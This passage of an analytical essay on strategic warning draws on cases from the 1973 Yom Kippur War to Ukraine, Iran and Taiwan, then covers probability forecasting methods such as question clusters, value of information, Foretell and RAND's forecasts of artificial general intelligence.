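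Some signs were more diagnostic than the troops. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was officially at war with Israel, made the secret visit to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv that Brookings describes. He told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian units were in position to attack, though historians argue about how clear a warning he gave. On 4 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which a military exercise would have given it no reason to do. The flights did not prove that an Arab attack was coming, because the Soviets might have quarrelled with their hosts or feared that Israel would strike first. But if the flights were even ten times as likely with an Arab attack coming as without one, an analyst who had put the chance of war at 2% should have raised it to about 17%.

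American and Israeli analysts also reassured each other. Charles Allen, who helped write the American estimates, said the vigour of the Israelis' replies had a tremendous effect on the CIA. Meanwhile the Israelis were wavering and had asked for guidance, according to an account in Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. Each side took the other's calm as independent confirmation, but both were relying on the same assumption that the Arabs would not start a war they could not win.

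Israel's defence depended on about 48 hours' warning, the time it needed to call up its reserves. Its leaders were convinced only in the early hours of 6 October, when a trusted source told the head of the Mossad that war would begin that day. They had some reason to be reluctant, because that spring Israel had called up some reservists after similar signs, at considerable expense, and no attack had come. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had said then that war was unlikely, so he had a good record going into October.

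### Afghanistan in 2021

In 1973 analysts left out the future that occurred. In 2021 American officials did expect that the Afghan government might fall after their troops left, and argued about how long it would last. Newspapers reported their estimates at the time:

| Date in 2021 | Events | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March | American withdrawal under discussion | Taliban could control most of the country two to three years after a withdrawal |
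| Late June | Taliban had taken dozens of rural districts since May | Government could fall as soon as six months after the withdrawal |
| 10–11 August | Taliban had taken nine provincial capitals in under a week | Kabul could fall within 90 days, or even 30 |
| 15 August | Taliban entered Kabul | |

The indicators always moved the estimates in the right direction, but too slowly. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. By August the estimates had shrunk from years to months and then to weeks, and that trend was a reason to suspect that 90 days was too long.

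Officials relied heavily on troop numbers. In July 2021 President Biden compared 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police with some 75,000 Taliban. But many of the 300,000 existed only on paper, and the rest would fight only if they expected others to. Each garrison that surrendered made the next surrender more likely. Places that surrendered without a fight were therefore better evidence of collapse than the total number of districts lost, but the withdrawal had removed many of the Americans who could have observed how each place fell.

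In mid-July, 23 members of the embassy staff warned Washington in a cable that the government could collapse soon after the troops left. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said after Kabul fell that nothing he had seen pointed to a collapse in 11 days. Both accounts can be true, because a warning of rapid collapse need not give a date.

The six-month estimate also didn't suit the decision, because officials planning an evacuation needed to know the chance that Kabul would fall before they could finish one. If a government has an even chance of surviving six months, and the risk is the same every month, it has an 11% chance of falling in the first month. That is above the border commander's 5% threshold, although "six months" sounds like plenty of time. The State Department's review later found that senior officials had given too little thought to worst cases and how quickly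 they might come. The United States and its partners flew out more than 120,000 people in the last two weeks of August from an airport surrounded by the Taliban.

### Russia's build-up around Ukraine

A few months after the fall of Kabul, American officials told their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. According to the Washington Post's account, excerpted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022), some Europeans distrusted the warning because they thought the Americans had just overrated the Afghan government. Officials in Paris and Berlin also remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons. Only Britain and the Baltic states accepted the warning, according to LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022).

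Russia's troop build-up on the Ukrainian border in autumn 2021 did not by itself justify a warning of invasion. Russia had massed a large force there in April without attacking, and part of that force had stayed nearby, as The Intercept (2022) reported. The autumn build-up was easy to see, but it was also consistent with another threat that would not lead to an attack.

The Americans and the British had better signs. Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, later said that Russia had sharply increased funding for military contingencies and reserve forces while underfunding pressing needs such as the pandemic response. Hot Air's *U.S. struggled to convince allies, and Zelensky, of risk of Ukraine invasion* (2022) quotes this among the details that convinced American officials that Russia was not merely trying to intimidate. A government that was only bluffing would have had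 little reason to spend money where nobody could see it. Units that had come west for a large exercise in September did not go home. Officials later learned that Russia was moving medical supplies, including blood, towards the border.

American officials distinguished Russia's preparations for invading Ukraine from President Putin's decision to invade. In December the White House said that he had not yet made up his mind. Lanteaume (2022) reported in *U.S. Officials Say Russia Preparing Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* that on 6 February, with 110,000 Russian troops in place, officials still could not tell whether he had. On 18 February President Biden said he was "convinced" that Putin had decided. Officials were less accurate about the date. They had pointed to 16 February and then to the last days of the Winter Olympics, which closed on the 20th, but the invasion came on the 24th.

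French military intelligence followed the same build-up and considered an invasion one of Russia's options. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defence staff, told journalists that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other choices. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that "thousands" of scenarios remained open. He was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began and needed help to get out.

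Many Ukrainian and Western analysts reasoned like the French. They thought that a little over 100,000 troops were too few to take cities such as Kyiv and Kharkiv. In January a group of Ukrainian military experts said that an attempt to seize most of the country had no chance of success. The Moscow Times (2025) notes that they were right about the outcome. But the Kremlin expected Ukraine to collapse, and some Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade.

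The French analysts and the Ukrainian experts made nearly the same error as Kovar, using their own forecast of the war to judge whether someone else would start it. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had accepted that he might lose, and Putin expected to win easily. A set of futures should therefore include both an attacker who accepts heavy losses and one who does not expect them. To judge the second possibility, analysts need evidence of what the attacker believes, such as plans for the occupation. In January the American and British governments said publicly that Russian intelligence was recruiting Ukrainians to take over the government.

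We can't tell from one invasion how wrong the French were. If they had put the chance at 30% and the Americans had put it at 80%, the invasion would be evidence for the American estimate over the French one by a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Even a 30% chance would have been enough to justify preparing.

### The Institute for the Study of War's forecasts

Most of the governments' reasoning is still secret. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank that works from open sources, published its futures, indicators and forecasts as the crisis developed. These are its views on a full-scale invasion:

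| Date | Full-scale invasion | What the institute expected instead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2021 | A drive on Kyiv is "unlikely" | Deployments to Belarus or occupied Donbas, possibly limited incursions |
| 11 December | "Very unlikely" this winter | Troops to Belarus, possibly openly into occupied Donbas |
| 27 January 2022 | Will not happen this winter | Open deployment to Donbas by mid-February, perhaps with air and missile attacks across Ukraine |
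| 18 February | Russia has the forces for it | An attack of some kind before 21 February |
| 21 February | Not at once | An attack in the east and air strikes, then probably a pause |
| 22 February | Not at once | Seizure of the rest of Donetsk and Luhansk provinces |

Russia attacked on 24 February from the north, east and south, and sent columns straight towards Kyiv.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Indicators and Thresholds for Russian Military Operations in Ukraine and/or Belarus*, dated 7 December 2021, lists 22 main indicators. Analysts marked seven as "tripped", seven as partially tripped and eight as not tripped. The tripped indicators included a drop in the railway capacity left for commercial freight. The list is more careful than most because it often states what would count as tripping an indicator, and it notes that several indicators, such as the mobilisation of the airborne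 forces, might not show up in open sources even if they occurred.

The futures were less well suited to the indicators. The institute said its three courses of action were "in no way mutually exclusive", and most of the military signs fitted all of them. More artillery in southern Russia could support an invasion or a move into Donbas, so readers who saw that sign could expect some action but couldn't tell which.

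The clearest example is Belarus, where the list gave a Russian deployment as a sign of the most dangerous course of action. But Kagan, Bugayova and colleagues, in *Putin's Likely Courses of Action in Ukraine*, had forecast in December that Russia would very likely send troops to Belarus whether or not it invaded. If the deployment was certain before an invasion and 90% likely without one, its likelihood ratio was only 1.1. The troops arrived in January, and the institute's view of an invasion did not change. That was consistent with the forecast, but it meant that a sign the list had marked as alarming no longer served as a warning.

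Kagan and colleagues told readers not to judge Putin's intentions by the build-up itself. They wanted analysts to watch how the Kremlin was preparing public opinion and to look for plans to govern Ukraine after an invasion, though they expected these to be hard to see in open sources. Their companion report, *Putin's likely course of action in Ukraine* (2021), gave another reason for doubt, that Putin "is rarely so obvious". Grabo noted of earlier crises that plentiful evidence can make analysts sceptical.

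*Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine* (Kagan, Clark and colleagues, 2022) forecast in January that Putin was unlikely to attack from the north before his troops there were ready, because he could choose his moment. The forces north of Ukraine consisted mainly of single battalion groups from many different brigades, which had held few large exercises together. In the south, whole brigades and regiments had trained with aircraft and air defences. Putin attacked from the north anyway, and that attack failed within weeks. The northern forces' lack of joint training was a good indicator of how the attack would go but a poor indicator of whether Putin would order it.

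In the final week before the invasion, the institute was waiting for Putin to justify a war publicly. Kagan, Clark and colleagues (2022) wrote in the *Russia-Ukraine Warning Update* of 21 February that, without a clear narrative for conquering the whole country, they expected the war to begin in the east. In the next day's *Russia-Ukraine Warning Update*, Clark and Kagan still expected Putin to move in phases and watch the response. He gave his justification in a televised speech on the morning of the invasion, too late to serve as an indicator.

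The Institute for the Study of War deserves credit for dated forecasts that anyone can check. It was right about Belarus, and its forecast of an attack before 21 February, in *Ukraine Conflict Update 1* (2022), was wrong by three days. But its forecasts also reached people with decisions to make. Ponomarenko's *US think tank* (2021) reported the December forecast to readers in Kyiv under a headline saying that Russia was unlikely to invade.

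### A correct warning and a wrong forecast of the war

Governments that had foreseen the invasion mostly expected Russia to win quickly. General Milley reportedly told members of Congress two weeks beforehand that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours, according to The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?*. Whether Russia would attack was a separate question from how the war would go. The Americans were right about the attack but wrong about the course of the war, while the French and the Ukrainian experts were wrong about the attack but right about the course of the war.

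Hew Strachan, a military historian, lists the assumptions behind the expected Russian victory in Ukraine in a foreword that the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reprinted. Analysts started from counts of men and equipment, such as Russia's 900,000 active troops against Ukraine's 209,000. But newspapers put the Russian force on the border at about 175,000, fewer than Ukraine's total, though it had a large local advantage north of Kyiv. Analysts also discounted the Ukrainian army's eight years of fighting in Donbas. Reports on Ukrainian troops from the British officers who had trained them went into a separate file and did not reach the people writing strategic assessments.

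Analysts had just overrated the Afghan army's will to fight, and may have overcorrected when they judged Ukraine's. General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called that a bad assessment.

Many analysts expected Russia's invasion of Ukraine to be a quick conquest followed by an insurgency, so the futures they considered did not include an invasion that stalled outside Kyiv. O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, argues that pessimism about Ukraine's chances restricted military support before February 2022, because aid seemed pointless if the war would end before anyone could use it. If the commander's costs applied to weapons as well, they would be worth sending whenever Ukraine's chance of holding out was above 5%, so a government would be right to withhold them only if it was at least 95% sure of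 a collapse.

### Acting on the warning

The Biden administration acted on the warnings by releasing intelligence to the public, sharing more with Ukraine and its allies, and preparing sanctions. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, credits the warnings with persuading the president, which Jones regards as the test of useful warning. Jones thinks that disclosure helped to unite NATO but is limited as a deterrent, and it did not stop Putin from invading. Each disclosure also shows the adversary which person or organisation the Americans are spying on. A government that publishes warnings also risks losing credibility each time a predicted date passes without an attack, as RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* describes.

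Acting openly on the warning could itself harm Ukraine. In January President Zelensky asked Biden to calm the messaging because it was causing panic in the markets. He later said that if his government had sown chaos before the invasion, people would have fled and the Russians would have "devoured" the country. Valery Zaluzhny, the head of the armed forces, wanted to mobilise sooner. The commander's 5 units for preparing, and the resulting 5% threshold, are therefore too low for a country whose money and people may leave when it prepares openly.

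Waiting was dangerous too, since the Atlantic Council estimated during the build-up that Russia could attack with less than twelve hours of unambiguous warning. A government that accepts an attack is coming can also prepare for it in the wrong place. Ukraine's planners expected the main attack in Donbas and thought the force north of Kyiv was a diversion.

### Israel's attack on Iran, June 2025

Iran's leaders misjudged the timing of Israel's attack. They had planned for one if nuclear talks with the United States failed, and the next round was due in Oman on 15 June. On 11 June the United States began withdrawing staff from its embassy in Baghdad and let military families leave the Gulf. The next day the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked early on 13 June.

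Officials close to the Iranian leadership told The New York Times that day that they had dismissed reports of an imminent attack as propaganda meant to win concessions at the talks. The evacuation fitted that reading, since a government applying pressure might also move its diplomats. But the Iranians had assumed that no attack would come until the talks ended, so they treated every sign before 15 June as part of the bargaining.

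The senior commanders of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force met at one base despite an instruction not to gather, and Israel killed them there. Sleeping in different places for a few days would have taken so little effort that even a 1% chance of attack justified it. These accounts come from unnamed officials who had a strong motive to blame the dead commanders, but the dates, the evacuation and the deaths are public and support the main point.

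### Why failures fill the record

Studies of warning draw mostly on cases of surprise. Grabo observed that successes may go unnoticed even inside government, because people can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster, and "A non-event attracts no attention." Historians' records of failures are therefore poor evidence of how often analysts are right.

Suppose armies mass on borders 200 times, analysts dismiss the threat every time, and 20 of the crises end in attack. Historians who study only those 20 will find that analysts explained away the signs in every case. They would find the same if only four crises had ended in attack. But at the commander's costs, mobilising all 200 times would cost 1,000 units, which is worthwhile if it avoids the 2,000 units of losses from 20 attacks but not if it avoids only the 400 from four. Analysts can tell which case they are in only by also counting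 the crises that ended without an attack.

Successful warnings also distort the historical record. Suppose ten governments plan attacks, analysts detect six of the plans, and the defenders' preparations make three of those six governments back down. Seven attacks take place, and four of them are surprises. Historians would count a surprise rate of 57%, although analysts missed only 40% of the plans, and the three cancelled attacks would look like false alarms.

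In October 1994 Iraq moved elite divisions towards Kuwait, the United States rushed forces to the Gulf, and the Iraqis pulled back. The warning may have prevented a second invasion, or Saddam Hussein may have been bluffing. Israel's call-up in the spring of 1973 raises the same question. Archives or defectors sometimes settle such cases decades later, but by then the analysts already have a reputation for false alarms.

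The cases above show how warning can fail, but not how often each kind of failure happens. Nor do they show that alternative futures would have prevented the failures, since nobody reran the crises with a better list. Knowing the outcome also makes the right signs stand out. CSIS's *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* similarly argues that a fair judgement of Putin's decision depends on what was known when he made it. The best protection against hindsight is a record that analysts write before the outcome, for quiet crises as well as violent ones. The CIA's 1969 experiment on a possible war between the Soviet Union and China left such a record, whatever its weaknesses, and the institute's dated lists on Ukraine are another.

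### Indicators for Taiwan

Analysts can now make such a record for Taiwan. Two Washington think tanks, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, publish regular updates on China and Taiwan, and Taiwan's defence ministry gives daily counts of Chinese aircraft and ships nearby. In 2022, John Culver, a former CIA analyst of the Chinese military, published a list of signs of a coming invasion with the Carnegie Endowment. He expected China to increase missile production sharply at least a year before invading, bring its money home from abroad, stop discharging soldiers, and later suspend normal training to overhaul its equipment.

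China has choices short of invasion. It could blockade the island with its navy, or have its coast guard inspect merchant ships and call it law enforcement, which analysts call a quarantine. The signs differ in how well they separate these futures. The ratings here are rough judgements:

| Sign | Large exercise | Quarantine or blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many aircraft and warships around the island | Expected | Expected | Expected |
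| Coast guard stops merchant ships | Unlikely | Expected | Possible |
| China rushes to bring money home | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Army stops discharging soldiers | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Civilian ferries gather in ports facing Taiwan | Possible | Unlikely | Expected |
| Field hospitals receive blood | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |

The daily aircraft count gets the most attention but is the least useful indicator of which future is coming. It has also become somewhat less useful as an alarm, since Taiwan counted about 1,700 Chinese military flights into its air defence zone in 2023 and more than 3,000 in 2024, and no attack followed in either year. Even if China does not intend to deceive, repeated flights can make Taiwan less alert to a real attack, as Egypt's exercises at the Suez Canal did to Israel before the 1973 war.

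Culver's signs are far more diagnostic, but they describe a careful government preparing for a long war. Russia attacked Kyiv with an army that had not prepared for one. If Chinese leaders expected Taiwan to give in within days, they might skip the year of missile production and leave their money abroad. Analysts who waited for the full list would then repeat the reasoning of January 2022. They could instead write one list for a leader who expects a hard war and another for a leader who expects an easy one, and look for evidence of which they face.

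A blockade would give shorter warning, because China could turn an exercise into one without moving many more ships. Taiwan imports nearly all its natural gas and stores less than two weeks' supply, so its government cannot wait for a sign that distinguishes a blockade from an exercise, such as China's coast guard stopping a tanker. It can fill the tanks whenever a large exercise begins, though some early deliveries will prove unnecessary if the ships go home.

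## Combining scenarios with probability forecasts

Analysts who use Culver's list of signs for Taiwan have to wait until a sign appears. If they rewrote each sign as a question with a date, such as whether China will stop discharging soldiers before next July, forecasters could estimate how likely each sign is now and revise the estimate every week.

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) made the general case for combining scenarios with probability forecasts, because they think the two methods have opposite faults. RAND had just described four possible Chinas for 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Officials who must allow for China rising, falling and everything in between have little reason to prefer one policy to another. Forecasters can be precise, but only about narrow questions, such as the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at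 least two Americans by the end of December. Officials want to know how far China will threaten American interests over decades. That question, like the ministry's about military pressure, is too vague for forecasts to be scored.

### Question clusters

Scoblic and Tetlock's remedy is the question cluster, a group of short-term questions whose answers would probably differ from one future to another. Each question must be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer, a requirement they call the "clairvoyance test". The events in the Israeli experiment of 1975 were this clear. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes the test, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. For the future in which China triumphs, they suggest three questions: whether China will control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020; whether its economy will grow by more than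 10% in 2023; and when its state broadcaster will have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America.

If forecasters raised the chance of China controlling Itu Aba from 10% to 20%, the US Navy could act on that alone, though officials would learn little from it about China's place in the world in 2050. If the forecasts for the whole cluster of questions moved in the same direction, officials might reconsider their strategy.

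This method is close to what warning staffs do with indicators, but Scoblic and Tetlock expect several improvements. Precisely worded questions settle beforehand what counts as, for example, a large troop movement. Questions that could disprove a scenario counteract people's tendency to find evidence for a future they have imagined. A varied cluster of questions keeps analysts from putting too much weight on one sign. They think the most important improvement is that a forecast can give warning before the event happens.

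They argue for these benefits without measuring them, and at least one of their own questions was poor. China's economy had not grown by 10% in any year since 2010, so the answer was almost certain to be no, and officials would have learned almost nothing from it. To choose good questions, planners need some measure of how much they would learn from the answers.

### From scenarios to questions

In 2026, RAND and Metaculus published a fuller five-step procedure, integrated strategic forecasting, that includes such a measure. It involves project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the officials who will use the results.

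The group first agrees on the issue, the time period and the purpose. For the border ministry, the issue is the neighbour's military pressure, the period is the next five years, and the purpose is to choose what to buy.

The group then writes scenarios in the usual way and breaks them down into parts. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) places sub-drivers and signals below each driver. Sub-drivers are the driver's elements, and signals are particular events or measurements that show which way it is moving. If the driver is what the neighbour's government wants, a sub-driver might be whether it is equipping its army to take territory, and a signal might be purchases of bridging equipment.

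The group rewrites each signal as a question that passes the clairvoyance test, such as "Will the neighbour's army take delivery of at least 40 bridge-laying vehicles before 1 January 2028?" It keeps the questions with the highest value of information, meaning those whose answers are likely to change people's beliefs about the scenarios the most. In the third step, it puts these questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driver.

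Forecasters then give probabilities and reasons, which the group uses to update the scenarios. If the outcome of a question contradicts an assumption, the group re-examines the drivers. Finally, it briefs officials on what has changed, at a time that suits their planning calendar, and starts the cycle again. Most defence scenario programmes have left out these last two steps.

### How much one answer would teach

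Suppose the ministry defines the four futures in its matrix so that exactly one must happen. Its staff gives each a probability and judges how likely the army would be to buy the bridging vehicles in each. Bayes' rule supplies the rest of this table:

| | Exercises | Seizure | Sabotage | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 50% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Chance that the army buys the vehicles | 10% | 40% | 10% | 70% |
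| Probability after a yes (rounded) | 24% | 29% | 12% | 34% |
| Probability after a no | 57% | 11% | 28% | 4% |

These figures imply a 21% chance of a yes. A yes would raise the chance of invasion by 24 points, and a no would lower it by 6. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average change is about 10 points.

The staff can compare this with other questions. Suppose the president is 50% likely to publicly threaten war if only exercises are coming, 60% before a seizure or sabotage, and 70% before an invasion. Suppose also that a newspaper has a 5% chance of getting a genuine occupation plan before an invasion, and a 0.1% chance otherwise.

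| Question | Chance of a yes | Invasion after a yes | Invasion after a no | Average movement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the army buy the bridging vehicles? | 21% | 34% | 4% | 9.9 |
| Will the president threaten war? | 56% | 13% | 7% | 2.8 |
| Will a newspaper publish an occupation plan? | 0.6% | 85% | 9.6% | 0.9 |

The occupation plan would be by far the most dramatic news, but it will probably never appear, so the question about it has the lowest value of information.

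An answer can also change beliefs without changing a decision. Suppose anti-tank mines would cost 15 units and save 100 in an invasion. The ministry should then buy them if the chance of invasion is above 15%, so at 10% it would not buy. Neither answer about the president's threats would raise the chance above 15%, so that question is worthless for this decision, even though it moves beliefs three times as far as the question about the occupation plan. The occupation plan question is worth about 0.4 units, because a yes would lead the ministry to buy.

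The bridging question is worth much more. Without it, the ministry does not buy and expects to lose 10 units. With it, the ministry buys if the answer is yes, which adds 3.1 units to the expected loss, and accepts the remaining risk if it is no, which adds 3.0. The expected loss is then 6.1 units, so the answer is worth 3.9.

That assumes the answer arrives while there is still time to buy mines. A forecast helps if it might not. Suppose news of a factory contract leads forecasters to raise the chance of a yes from 21% to 50%. The ministry can average the two bottom rows of the first table to get a 19% chance of invasion, and buy mines before the neighbour's army receives a single vehicle. This is right only if the news affects the chance of invasion solely by making the bridging vehicles more likely. If the neighbour ordered them because floods had washed away its road bridges, the forecast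 for the vehicles should rise but the chance of invasion should not change.

If forecasters had said 50% on the first day, with no news to explain it, their forecast would have conflicted with the 21% implied by the ministry's own figures. Either the forecasters or the staff would have been wrong about the neighbour's aims or about how armies buy bridges.

### Foretell

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had tried a simpler version on a public forecasting platform called Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, combined rising or falling tension between the United States and China with growth or decline in the American AI industry to get three scenarios for 2025. In the first, both tensions and the industry grew. In the second, the industry boomed while tensions fell. In the third, tensions rose while the industry declined. They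 left out the fourth combination after experts told them it was unlikely.

They broke the scenarios into predictors, such as rising tension, and found measurable quantities for each. For tension they used trade between the two countries, visas for highly accomplished Chinese citizens, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 people, most of them graduate students, had registered as forecasters.

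Foretell measured how far the crowd's forecast departed from the past trend. It did not estimate how likely each measurement was under each scenario. The team projected each quantity forward from its history and subtracted the projection from the crowd's forecast. It then divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range in which the figure should fall if the old pattern continued. For 2021, the crowd expected trade of $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the "trend departure" was 0.9.

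The four measures of tension departed by an average of 0.6 toward more tension, which favoured the first and third scenarios. By 2025 tensions had risen and the AI industry was booming, much as in the first scenario. The crowd was therefore right about the direction, but its forecasts had ruled out only one of the three scenarios.

The size of a surprise is a poor substitute for a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a sign is in each scenario. The largest departure by far, 5.2, was for software jobs that people could do from home, at the height of the pandemic. Page and colleagues had listed remote work as a predictor of the scenario in which tensions fell, and this one figure would have put that scenario first in a simple average of all the predictors. They avoided the mistake by not adding up the predictors, which they thought would magnify errors in how they had chosen and weighted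 them. Comparing likelihoods would have dealt with the problem more directly, since a pandemic would have sent programmers home in all three scenarios.

CSET later compared the crowd's forecasts with the projections on 16 quantities. On the same scale, the crowd's average error was 0.28, against 0.54 for the projections. The crowd was clearly closer on nine quantities, the projections were closer on two, and the other five were ties. But about two-thirds of the crowd's total advantage came from three quantities, including remote jobs, where the pandemic had visibly broken the trend. Some questions also stayed open into the period being forecast, so a few forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

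In CSET's other published version of the analysis, the crowd's error is 0.34 and the projections' error is about 0.55. The versions also differ on whether defence contracts for AI ended above or below their trend. Even if a question passes the clairvoyance test, its answer can change when someone corrects the data.

For Foretell's second trial, described in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) interviewed 17 people from the Department of Defense, industry and universities about the department's future relationship with Silicon Valley. Ten expected it to improve over five years, and seven expected it to stay the same or get worse. From the interviews, Page chose 19 quantities and events that the participants thought would affect the relationship or show its state. The participants and a crowd of 382 people then forecast them.

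The optimists and the others differed most on how many Americans would lack confidence in the armed forces, the revenue of the largest technology companies, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. On all three, the crowd agreed with the less optimistic group. These differences were statistically significant, but with 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance, and a group of seven is very small.

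The trial also exposed a disagreement that no forecast could settle. Nearly half of the optimists thought that a stronger American technology industry would improve the relationship, and none of the others did. If both groups had accepted a forecast that the industry would boom, their expectations for the relationship would have differed even more.

### Conditional trees

Page let the participants' interests determine the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute went further and measured how useful each question was. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) took up a particularly hard question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct or proximate cause.

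Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would change their estimate, usually at three intermediate dates. These events form a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how much more likely extinction becomes if an event happens. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or did not happen.

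The researchers compared the interview questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two existing platforms. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would seldom arise by chance. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than every popular question.

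The absolute figures are much less impressive. The best interview question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective, would remove an expected 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The popular questions were easy to beat because people who write questions for a public platform are not trying to find ones that bear on extinction. The eight superforecasters also spent no more than a minute on each question.

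The most informative sign, AI having killed many people, would again come too late to be of much use as a warning. The best question due by 2030 was more practical, asking whether AI would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year or keep 5% of its voters from a national election. The superforecasters, most of whom doubted that AI would cause extinction, learned most from questions about concrete harms like these. The experts, who were more worried, also valued questions about whether developers could make advanced AI safe. A ministry whose staffs disagree may likewise need a different question for each staff.

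### The end of RAND's platform

Foretell became INFER, a University of Maryland programme that RAND took over in 2024. According to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, RAND wanted to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting operation on questions that matter to US policy. INFER's forecasters worked for RAND teams studying Russian propaganda before the German elections and China's semiconductor industry, and for a government client interested in global trouble spots.

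RAND has since closed the RAND Forecasting Initiative and gave no reason in its closing notice. According to the initiative's archived site, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions over seven seasons.

The archive shows that a question in a cluster could draw few forecasts. A Foretell question of December 2020 asked what percentage of the top five chip-equipment makers' revenue would come from China in 2021. Its cluster also covered trade in chips and chipmaking machines. Only 63 people made forecasts, 84 in total, so most never updated theirs. The answer came in May 2022, almost 18 months after the question opened.

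Later questions covered even longer periods. RAND's forecasters estimated whether a Chinese organisation would make a machine for printing advanced chips at 140 wafers an hour before 2026, and whether one would make or sell a more advanced type, at 90 wafers an hour, before 2030. The platform closed before 2030. If a cluster of questions is about a future ten years away, an organisation has to keep asking them for ten years.

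RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared the crowd with a panel of experts using the Delphi method, in which members answer in rounds and revise after seeing the others' reasons. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the panel was slightly more accurate. But only the first question had reached its deadline when the study came out in May 2026, so it is weak evidence that panels forecast more accurately than crowds.

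### Fitting forecasts into intelligence work

Analysts made almost no use of the forecasts from their own agencies' tournament. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper published in May, propose using forecasting to strengthen the structured techniques analysts already use, without replacing any of them. These techniques include scenario planning and exercises in which a "red team" plays the adversary. Analysts would borrow probabilistic reasoning, ways of stating uncertainty in numbers, and careful question design from forecasters.

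The commander's staff might keep its grid of indicators but turn each row into a question with a date and a source for the answer. An officer playing the enemy would propose the questions a deceiver would most like the staff to ask. The report would still present the three futures, with a probability beside each important indicator.

Including forecasts in analysts' reports is a sensible way to overcome resistance from analysts who see forecasting as a rival to their judgement, but it may not change how decisions are made. If analysts add forecasts only after choosing their conclusions, the forecasts will have as little influence as they did when nobody read them.

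### Artificial general intelligence

RAND has applied similar advice to a future whose timing its researchers cannot predict. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues) reviewed forecasts of when AI systems will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction.

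The forecasts of advanced AI reviewed had mostly moved earlier, but they still varied widely. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power pointed to the 2030s, while some heads of AI laboratories said one to four years. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two events sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart, which shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question.

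Sarma and colleagues therefore tell planners to use the forecasts to structure scenarios rather than build a plan around one date. They compare this with planning for a war over Taiwan, where officials prepare without first agreeing on how likely it is. The comparison works for choosing which scenarios to study, but not for deciding how much to spend on each, as the example of the ten quiet borders showed.

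They also want triggers for reopening the plan, such as AI systems completing software engineering projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which general AI is far off.

By late 2026 AI was close to the software trigger, and on a generous reading had already passed it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in skilled human working time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put this length at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, public models would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in a little under six months, around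 May 2027. A planner who needs six months to revise a plan would need to start now to finish by about then.

A generous reading of the trigger would count projects in which many AI agents work together. The AI company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of agents had written a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page mathematical proof in 24 days, which would have taken people far longer than several weeks. Whether this meets the trigger depends on whether code for a proof checker counts as software engineering and whether agents directed by Axiom's staff were working on their own, so the trigger would fail the clairvoyance test.

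The research trigger is even harder to check. If AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code and coding takes up 40% of its researchers' time, AI has automated 90% of the coding but only 36% of the work. Sarma and colleagues say that the laboratories are best placed to track such a figure, but may not want to share it with competitors or regulators. They recommend that the laboratories agree on a standard measure. Until they do, an outside planner cannot tell whether AI has reached the trigger.

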